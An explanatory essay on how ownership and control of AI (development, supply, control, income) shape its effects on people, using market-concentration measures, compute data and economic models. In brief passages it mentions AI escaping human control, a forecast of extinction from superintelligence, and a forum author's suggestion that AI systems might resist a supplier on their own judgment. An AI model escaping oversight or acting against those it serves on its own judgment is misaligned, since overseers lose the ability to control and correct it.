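# Concentrated or Distributed AI: How Ownership and Control Shape the Effects of Advanced AI on People

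## The claim and the two worlds it compares

The ownership and control of artificial intelligence is a subject in economics and AI governance. It covers who holds the legal rights to AI systems and the machines that run them, who decides what those systems do, and how this affects workers, small firms, customers and citizens. Much of the writing on it rests on the claim that the effects of advanced AI on people depend less on how capable it is than on who owns and controls it.

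The claim has stronger and weaker versions. Scientific American's opinion piece *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* makes it in the title, though the piece itself starts from a lawsuit over data Google collected from people using its browser's private mode. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls the contest over AI "a fight about power, not progress". A piece from Loyola University Chicago argues that the lasting questions about AI may concern ownership, access and distribution more than cognition, since the models draw on a vast shared stock of human work while private firms set the price of using them. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) makes an economic version of the claim, arguing that a few firms' control of data, computing power and models could determine who gets to innovate and compete.

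These writers mostly describe and criticize the current market. They seldom compare it with the same technology under different owners, so it is hard to tell how much of a harm comes from the owners and how much would have happened anyway. To be falsifiable, the claim must be that, at a given level of technology, who owns and controls AI determines how it affects people. This claim depends on three premises.

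Premise 1: Ownership and control can vary while the technology stays the same.

Premise 2: When they vary, people's lives change.

Premise 3: They change people's lives more than other factors, such as the law, the tax system or the AI's abilities.

Any of these three premises could be false while the others are true. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and if only a few firms can ever pay that, then the technology limits ownership to those firms and there is no second world to compare. Or ownership might vary freely and make no difference, just as a town can sell its waterworks without changing anyone's bill. Or it might make some difference, while labour law makes a much larger one. The claim that ownership "determines" the effects depends on the last premise, which is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing the effect of ownership with the effects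 of everything else.

The phrase "owns and controls" also combines two things that people often hold separately. Ownership is the legal right to an asset's income and to make decisions about it that no contract has settled. Control is the practical power to decide what an AI system does and who may use it. Both differ from access, which is permission to use an AI system on terms that someone else can change. A small shareholder in an AI company owns part of the company but doesn't control its AI systems. A chatbot subscriber has only access. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on rented machines controls its copy of the model but only has access to the machines.

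### How companies build and supply AI

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a job is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that the chips supply. The developer pays for training once, before anyone has used the model. Each use then adds an inference cost, which is higher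 for models that work through a problem in many steps before answering.

Someone who already has the weights can therefore skip the most expensive part, which is why it matters so much whether a developer releases them. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable machines. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an application or an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such arrangements in order of openness, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to downloadable weights and finally the release of the training data and code as well. The step to downloadable weights matters most for control because a developer can't withdraw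 the weights, as it could API access, once thousands of people have copied them.

A model is also only one part of what a user needs. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide the industry into five layers:

- hardware, chiefly the graphics chips that Nvidia designs
- cloud computing, meaning data centres that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out
- training data
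- foundation models, which developers can adapt to many different tasks
- applications, the products people see, such as ChatGPT

An accountant who uses a tax-drafting program deals only with the application, but every layer beneath it has an owner who could raise the price or refuse to supply, and sometimes the same company owns several layers. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) counted the layers in which the largest listed American AI firms do business. The average has risen from two of the five layers in the early 2000s to between three and four now, and some firms operate in all five. Frost and colleagues judge that this lets a handful of companies set the terms on which others get critical inputs. AI infrastructure means the chips, data centres, energy, models and services taken together,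 while AI capability means what AI systems can do for whoever is able to direct them.

In national accounts, the labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reproduces the official US definition of the labour share, which is the pay of labour in a sector divided by the value of that sector's output. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the US labour share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000. The timing of the fall is evidence against attributing it to AI. The FRED series shows a decline of 1.8%, or about one percentage point, over the year to the second quarter of 2026, so roughly ten of the eleven points had been lost by the middle of 2025.

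### The same technology in two sets of hands

The comparison needs two worlds that initially differ only in who owns and controls AI capability. In the concentrated world a few organisations do, and in the distributed world many people and organisations do. Both worlds have the same models, which make the same mistakes.

| | Concentrated world | Distributed world |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do | The same | The same |
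| Who owns and controls AI capability | A few organisations | Many people and organisations |
| How an ordinary firm gets AI | It rents access from one of the few | It chooses among many suppliers or runs its own copy |
| Who sets the price and the rules | The owner | Competing suppliers, or the firm itself |
| If a supplier refuses service | The firm may have nowhere else to go | The firm moves to another supplier |

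A world is distributed if there are many suppliers and customers can easily switch between them, even if most people don't run AI on their own hardware. The world in 2026 has features of both columns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so anyone can download something close to the leading technology. Yet in a study by MIT and Georgia Tech researchers that Brookings cites, closed models accounted for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, in which developers build their products around one company's interface and moving becomes costly and risky. Whatever the full explanation, having downloadable alternatives is not enough to produce a distributed world. Concentration also takes several forms, since the firms that develop, supply,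 control and own AI need not be the same.

The two worlds could differ in many ways that matter to people. Three get most of the attention here.

- Dependence is needing something that another party can withhold and for which no ready replacement exists.
- Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose if the two failed to agree.
- Professional identity is a person's sense of who they are that comes from their occupation.

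### An invented example: forty accountants

In an invented example, an accountancy practice has 40 accountants. With AI, it produces work worth $6.0m a year, or $150,000 per accountant. Without AI, the same people would produce $4.0m, or $100,000 each. Running the AI costs $0.2m a year in compute and upkeep, whoever runs it. The AI therefore adds $1.8m a year, which is the extra $2.0m of work minus the $0.2m running cost.

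The accountants file the same returns with the same software in both worlds, but the fee the practice pays for the AI can differ. In the concentrated world, a single supplier rents out the AI. It will not accept less than the $0.2m the service costs it, and the practice will not pay more than $2.0m, because above that it would earn more without AI. The fee can be anywhere between those limits. At $1.5m, for example, the practice is left with $4.5m, $0.5m more than it would have had without AI. In the distributed world, many interchangeable suppliers offer the same service, or the practice runs its own copy. A supplier that asked for $1.5m would lose the customer to one asking for $1.4m, and so on, until the fee was close to $0.2m and the practice kept nearly all of the $1.8m.

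The $4.0m is the practice's outside option, meaning what it would have if the present relationship ended, and the result of this arithmetic depends heavily on it. The example assumes that the accountants could still produce that much after years of relying on the software. It also doesn't yet account for how the money is divided within the practice, where the partners who own the firm and the accountants they employ may have very different claims on it.

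Two other simplifications favour the distributed world. First, the example keeps the $6.0m fixed, although rival practices would have the same cheap AI and might cut their fees, which would pass much of the gain on to clients. Second, the $0.2m covers only the cost of running the model. The example starts after the model has been trained, and a fee that competition has pushed down to running cost leaves nothing to pay for that training.

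### The dispute in 2026

On 23 August 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster David Senra he was worried that a handful of companies or people could end up in control of AI, with nobody else having a say in what it does to society. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*, reported the remarks the same day. Altman argued that some people are so frightened of AI escaping human control that they become willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and so end up handing control to a few humans. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and wants stronger government regulation. Three weeks later, in Revell (2026), *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, Altman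 named concentrated power and the loss of alignment (AI systems reliably doing what people intend) as the two things that could derail progress.

Altman has an obvious interest here, since OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed and would be one of the few owners in a concentrated world. He had also been much calmer a year before. In The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), he said he had once worried a lot about AI concentrating power but now worried less, because billions of people were using the technology and everyone who used it was becoming more capable. But those people only have access to ChatGPT, on terms that OpenAI may change. The accountants in the concentrated world are in the same position, and adding more users doesn't change that.

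Wernick (2026), in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, argues that people who would confine AI to a few licensed holders and people who would spread it widely are both asking who should hold the power, when they should be asking what rights everyone else has against the holder. The accountants' example shows why this is a serious objection. Suppose a regulator capped the single supplier's fee at $0.3m. The practice would keep $1.7m of the gain with one owner in the market, against $1.8m with many, so the cap would remove almost all of the difference that ownership was supposed to make. A defender of the claim can reply that the cap takes away part of the owner's control, since setting the price was one of the decisions that came with owning the system. That reply rescues the claim, but only by stretching "who owns and controls" to include a large part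 of the law.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime AI alignment researchers, deny the claim more drastically. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes the central sentence of their 2025 book, that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They want nobody to build one, while some other people who fear AI conclude that a few careful actors should control the strongest systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, then above some level of capability everyone dies in both worlds, regardless of who owns the AI.

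## What can be concentrated: development, supply, control and ownership

Altman's fear that a handful of people could control AI and his earlier comfort in its billions of users could both be justified in the same market, because a few firms may build all the best models while a very large number of people decide what to do with them. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* makes this point in reply to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had suggested asking whether AI's rapid rise, or "takeoff", will happen inside one organisation in one country or across many. The post argues that "concentrated" is too vague for that question and splits it into development, supply and control.

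Concentration is the extent to which a small number of independent parties hold a large part of something. Parties are independent if none of them takes orders from another or from a common owner, so ten subsidiaries of one company count as one party. The definition also needs to specify what is concentrated. For AI, the four main possibilities are development, supply, control and ownership.

- Development is concentrated if a few organisations build most of the leading models.
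- Supply is concentrated if a few organisations run the models and sell the service, whoever built them.
- Control is concentrated if a few people decide what AI systems do and who may use them.
- Ownership is concentrated if a few people receive most of the income from AI.

The post leaves out the income, which matters because money and power over AI can go to different people.

To see how each can vary alone, suppose that ten companies build tax-drafting models of about equal quality, a hundred hosting firms run them, accountants decide what to do with them, and millions of people hold the shares. Any one of these can change while the other three stay the same:

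- Development: nine of the ten developers close. The last one licenses its model to all hundred hosting firms.
- Supply: the ten developers carry on, but one cloud company buys all the hosting firms. It lets accountants adapt and use the models as they like.
- Control: the government orders every developer and host to make its models follow a ministry's instructions.
- Ownership: one family buys most of the shares in all these companies, in a non-voting class.

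People who want AI to be widely held often call for "democratising" it, but that word also has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its profits, and giving more people a say in its governance. Altman's billions of users are evidence only about use. Seger and colleagues warn that the four aims can conflict. When a company decides by itself to publish a model's weights, more people can use and develop AI, but if most of the public would have preferred the company to withhold the model, the release is a setback for democratic governance.

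### The objection that the dimensions form a chain

A commenter on the forum post argued that control cannot be separated from development and supply, asking, "How could one control AI without access to the hardware/software?" The commenter reasoned that whoever builds the models or runs the machines can cut everyone else off, and expected them to do so during a takeoff. On this view, control is concentrated if either development or supply is, even if it appears spread out in normal times, and must be spread out if both are.

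The author replied that renting gives people control. A company that rents a server from Amazon decides what software runs on it, even though Amazon hosts the machine and would have the final say in a conflict. Amazon mostly leaves its customers alone because it depends on their money and couldn't use all those servers itself. Contracts and law could further protect AI customers, just as they let people control the accounts their banks host. The author added that the AI systems might also resist a supplier that broke its obligations.

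A supplier's reliance on revenue protects its customers as a group much better than it protects any one of them. If a supplier has 100,000 customers like the accountancy practice, dropping one costs it 0.001% of its revenue. Very large customers are safer. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data centre capacity from xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX. Ending that arrangement would hurt a competitor, but SpaceX would lose a great deal of revenue.

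The comparison with Amazon's servers is also weaker for a supplier that has its own use for the machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving its users. OpenAI still needs customers to help pay for the research. But in a takeoff, the most valuable use of the machines might be to build the next model. The supplier would then have the least reason to keep serving customers at the time the commenter was worried about.

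A bank account is legally secure because courts and regulators will act against a bank that keeps its depositors' money. The author says a legislature could in future give AI customers rights closer to those of depositors. The author also accepts that control may turn out to be more concentrated than it seemed, for instance if a government nationalised the AI companies, but says this would show a mistake about who was in control, not a flaw in the categories. That seems right, but in saying so the author concedes a lot to the commenter. If it takes a dispute to reveal who is in control, then the number of people using a system on an ordinary day is poor evidence of who controls it.

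The commenter is wrong about the opposite case, however. Control can be concentrated even when development and supply are both spread out, as when a hundred independent hosting firms all obey one ministry. A supplier's power to cut people off also matters much less if they can switch to another supplier the same afternoon, so the chain holds only where customers have few alternatives. Control includes both daily direction (choosing the AI's tasks) and the last word (deciding when the parties disagree). People who rent AI usually have daily direction, while their supplier has the last word.

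### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few firms. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group data showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Very different markets can have the same total. It would be 67% whether each firm had about 22% or one had 60% and the others 3.5% each.

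The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes them by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 (100²) for a single supplier, 5,000 for two equal suppliers and 1,000 for ten. In the cloud example, three equal firms would contribute about 1,500 to the index, while the three unequal firms would contribute about 3,600. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

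Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same processing power.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
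| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The result, 2,219, is a little above the 2,000 that five equal firms would give. The estimates are uncertain (Google DeepMind's true figure could be from about 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the larger problem is that the index depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI roughly estimated that all the AI compute operating in the world at that time came to 16 million H100-equivalents. If the market is all of that compute, the same five developers contribute only about 325 to the index. Much of the remaining compute runs other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. Whether 2,219 or something much lower is the better number depends on whether people who wanted a leading model could make do with what the other chips offer.

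The index also treats every firm as independent. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, so a market can have many products but very few infrastructure owners. Market shares also don't show how easily customers can leave. A firm with 20% of a market may have more power over customers who can't switch than a firm with 80% has over customers who can switch easily.

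One measure specific to AI is the lag between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the best open-weight model on a collection of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

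Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind those models could be longer. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

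The same lag in months means a larger gap in what people can do with open and closed models when closed models improve faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that the length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. On these figures, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open one. If closed models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be about 3.

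Finally, models that lag the frontier by similar amounts can differ greatly in how much they are used. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model 100 days behind the frontier is more useful once the frontier has passed the level that most jobs need.

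### Where each dimension stood in late 2026

Development was moderately concentrated. On 1 September, in Mozilla's ranking of models by a general index of ability, the top four were closed and the next four were open-weight, or due to become so. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other measurements from 2026 mostly give longer lags than Raschka's 93 days:

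- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months between January and May, and in October a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Its earlier evaluations of open-weight models had found a gap of six to ten months.
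- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

Releasing weights does little to spread the development of leading models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires, so outsiders couldn't rebuild those models from scratch. A release does spread supply and control. Any hosting firm can run the model and undercut the developer's price, and a user with suitable machines can adapt it without asking anyone. But the developer can still decline to publish its next model, leaving users with copies that fall further behind the frontier each month.

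Supply was more concentrated, especially near the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers best known to the public, rent nearly all their compute, mainly from these five companies, but their use is growing fast. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

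Spending plans suggest that hardware will continue to have few owners. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In October, the four companies expected to spend a total of $720–740 billion over the whole year. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies, including these four, will spend $957 billion in 2026 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The four would account for about three quarters of that. Some of this money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

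*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter, that Google's share rose three percentage points over the year while Amazon's fell three, and that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. The ranking depends heavily on which layer is measured, since Anthropic sells cloud services that run almost entirely on other companies' chips.

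Closed models earn most of the revenue, but measures of use vary. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were open-weight. Seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into a finished, working product less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers' most common complaint, named by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or compute.

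Day-to-day control of AI is spread across many people. Around one billion people use OpenAI's products, by Epoch AI's count, for whatever they like within the company's rules. Far fewer people have the final say over how AI is used, except where someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

Who gets the income is harder to establish. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion by August. But much of that money goes to the cloud companies that supply the compute. Chip ownership doesn't show who gets the income either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that hold them without applying strict legal criteria, and outside investors may jointly own some of the data centres or have lent money against them. The 71% figure is therefore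 better evidence of who controls the chips than of who profits from them.

### The market for personal agents

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for example by booking a table or buying groceries, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released agents for the general public since mid-2026. If these six had equal market shares, the HHI would be about 1,667, just under the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

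Colville, who wrote the article alongside a report for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, expects much more concentration than that. An agent is more useful if it can read its owner's email and calendar, and a few companies already run those services for most people. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that the two companies could tie to their assistants, either by steering users to their own services or by sharing data in ways rivals can't match. A dominant company could charge shops a commission on every sale its agent made, or favour the shops that paid most. Colville accepts that these risks would be lower if users could easily switch agents. The market is only a few months old, so market shares so far are weak evidence of whether users will be able to do so.

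Agents also change how much users decide for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare three insurance policies still picks one, but someone who tells an agent to "sort out my insurance" leaves the choice to software whose maker may earn a commission on it. The number of users could stay at a billion while they make less of each decision themselves.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a single company supplies all AI, and 100 million pension savers own its shares in equal amounts. Ownership of the income is then very widely spread, but development, supply and control are as concentrated as they can be. The savers don't run the company, and most of them leave any votes to a fund manager. Their income from the shares also doesn't cancel out what they pay as customers. Say the company has 100,000 customers like the accountancy practice and charges each $1.5m for a service that costs $0.2m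 to run. Its profit, ignoring the cost of training, is $130 billion a year, or $1,300 for each saver. The practice pays $1.3m more than the running cost, which is $32,500 for each of its 40 accountants. An accountant who is one of these savers gets back 4% of that.

An open-weight model that runs only on rented machines is closer to the distributed world, but how close depends on the companies that rent out the machines. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding the model takes 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few small firms will buy that many, but they can rent them. If one cloud company refuses to serve them, they can take the same weights to another, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. If three cloud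 companies owned all the machines and followed the same policy, the right to download the weights would be of little use to such a firm. It could still run a smaller model on its own hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of its index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

Control of a state-owned national model can be concentrated or distributed. A public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the weights, the data and the training code. One public body developed the model, but anyone may now run it, change it or learn how to build another. A different government could train the same model, keep the weights in a ministry and decide which citizens may use it. The public would legally own the model in both countries, but only the second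 government could stop a citizen who had quarrelled with it from using the model.

The last case is a single supplier with a billion users. By the forum post's standard, control over this system could be widely spread, because a billion people choose what it does each day. But the supplier sets the price and decides what the system refuses to do and whose accounts to close. In Marciniak's account of when private companies begin to act like governments, the danger is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. We can't tell from the number of users whether they are in that position or have five other suppliers to turn to.

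## Does the technology itself decide who owns it?

The first premise fails if the technology itself rules out the distributed world. AI may favour large owners for two main reasons. Firms that use AI may be able to run branches from a head office where they used to need an independent owner on site. Training AI may also cost so much that the market has room for only one or two firms that make it.

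### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people, who can't put much of it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this argument still holds once AI can record and use that knowledge.

The model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one example, the managers run cafés and the headquarters belongs to the franchise. Either the manager or the headquarters owns each café's premises and ovens. Ownership matters because contracts are incomplete, meaning nobody can write down in advance exactly how much effort a manager should put into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. First the parties settle who owns the assets, then each decides how much effort to invest, and finally they divide the proceeds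 by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add over all the orders in which the parties could join.

A manager's reward therefore depends partly on what her effort would be worth if she and headquarters stopped working together. A manager who owns her café would keep that value, so she has more reason to learn local tastes than one who would have nothing to fall back on. Keeping the café is the same kind of outside option that limited the fee in the accountants' example.

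Two numbers determine how ownership affects her incentives. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that she could obtain alone with her own café. In the formula for her incentive, central ownership contributes λ/6 and local ownership contributes 1/6 + α/2, while the remaining term is the same in both. So central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

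λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

This condition holds when the proportional gain from coordination is more than three times the manager's autonomy. If she could obtain 30% of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 90%. When the condition holds, central ownership creates more value overall, because headquarters' own incentive is at least as strong under central ownership. Central ownership can also create more value when the condition fails, if headquarters' own effort matters a great deal.

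Now suppose, as Hayek did, that the manager can't pass her knowledge on to anyone else. The ovens are then useless to headquarters without her, and owning the second café adds nothing unless its manager cooperates too. Central ownership would take away the managers' fallback without strengthening anyone's incentives, so local ownership is always better. But if AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens. Either form of ownership can then be better, depending again on whether λ > 1 + 3α.

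Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. With N cafés, of which it can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With ten cafés and α = 0.3, λ must exceed about 2.73 if headquarters can process five of them, but only about 1.37 if it can process all ten. If coordination doubles the value of effort (λ = 2), headquarters must be able to process at least seven.

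The economic model concerns the efficient ownership of cafés, lorries and accountancy practices, not of AI companies. Its result could apply in either of the two worlds, so spreading AI widely doesn't guarantee that the firms using it stay small. The forty accountants, for example, might run their own copy of an open-weight model and still sell out to a national chain that used the same model to coordinate hundreds of offices.

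Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that favour local ownership. AI may continue to struggle with rare cases and physical skills. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself. Professional licensing may keep humans in charge, and people may simply prefer a human judge or therapist. Knowledge from headquarters can also move outwards, giving an independent café the expertise of a franchise. In slides for a workshop on the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) respond to the suggestion that AI might strengthen the periphery as much as the centre. They cite evidence that single AI agents beat complicated teams of agents. This answer is weak because the evidence concerns how to organise the software for a task, and ten thousand separately owned practices could each run a single agent.

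Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical evidence fits their theory but doesn't test it. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder said. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But retail has become more concentrated for many reasons, and most of the increase came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave the question of whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions to future research.

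### How many developers the market can pay for

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Natural monopolies often arise when fixed costs are high and each extra unit is cheap to produce. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, identifies features of natural monopoly in machine learning, where training a model is expensive and using it to answer a question is cheap.

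The number of developers that can survive depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training. Suppose there are 100,000 accountancy practices like the one in the example, and a model stays competitive for a year. The AI is worth up to $2.0m a year to each practice and costs $0.2m to run, so together the practices could pay at most $180 billion a year towards training. That would cover training for 180 developers if a model costs $1 billion to train, but for only one if it costs $100 billion.

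The figure of 180 is an upper limit, because developers selling identical models would cut prices until they had no money left for training. To survive, they need another source of money or an advantage that keeps their customers, such as a few months' lead or a model that is unusually good at one kind of work.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion to train and that serving OpenAI's users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, against expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025. The training figure leaves out most of the research between one model and the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, which would make the fixed cost closer to $5 billion. Revenue would still cover the fixed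 cost and the cost of serving users, but by a much smaller margin.

Both training costs and the market are growing. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on compute for leading models has roughly tripled every year. If training the accountants' model cost $1 billion in the first year and tripled annually while the market stayed the same, the $180 billion would pay for only two developers by the fifth year. If the market also tripled every year, it would still pay for 180 developers. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

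### Tipping and vertical integration

Korinek and Vipra worry most that the market could "tip", as markets did on the early internet, where many companies competed at a loss for years until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. Economies of scale, network effects, user data and inertia all helped the winners. AI models also have economies of scale, but their network effects are weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger joins. Goldstein and Salib add that user data matters less now that developers improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers.

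Inertia could still keep many users from switching, especially from agents that hold their emails and calendars. Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model does research faster and so gets further ahead. If that loop were strong enough, the technology would decide who owned the frontier models. So far, the gap between open-weight models and the best released models shows no sign of a runaway lead, but it leaves out unreleased models, which a developer would use to speed up its own research.

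A developer could also gain power by combining with a company above or below it in the supply chain. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, so it could have used its position to put pressure on OpenAI. Such combinations can also lower prices, because the combined company adds one profit margin instead of two. Barnett (2026) argues that large integrated platforms still face competition from one another and from specialised developers. That competition protects customers who can choose between platforms, but a developer that depends on a single platform is much more vulnerable.

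### Entry, prices and followers

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicted a tendency toward natural monopoly, a forecast that soon looked doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model at the time, but by November 2024 Vipra and Korinek counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs.

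Firms kept entering the market after that. Moonshot, which Korinek and Vipra listed in 2024 as a start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent, had the best open-weight model in late 2026. Prices also fell. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with its o3 model in early 2025, and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5 that August. The saving on a whole job is smaller than these prices suggest if the newer model processes more tokens to finish it. Even so, the price drop is hard to reconcile with a settled monopoly. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, published by ICLE, a think tank sceptical of antitrust intervention, says that durable market power in AI remains elusive.

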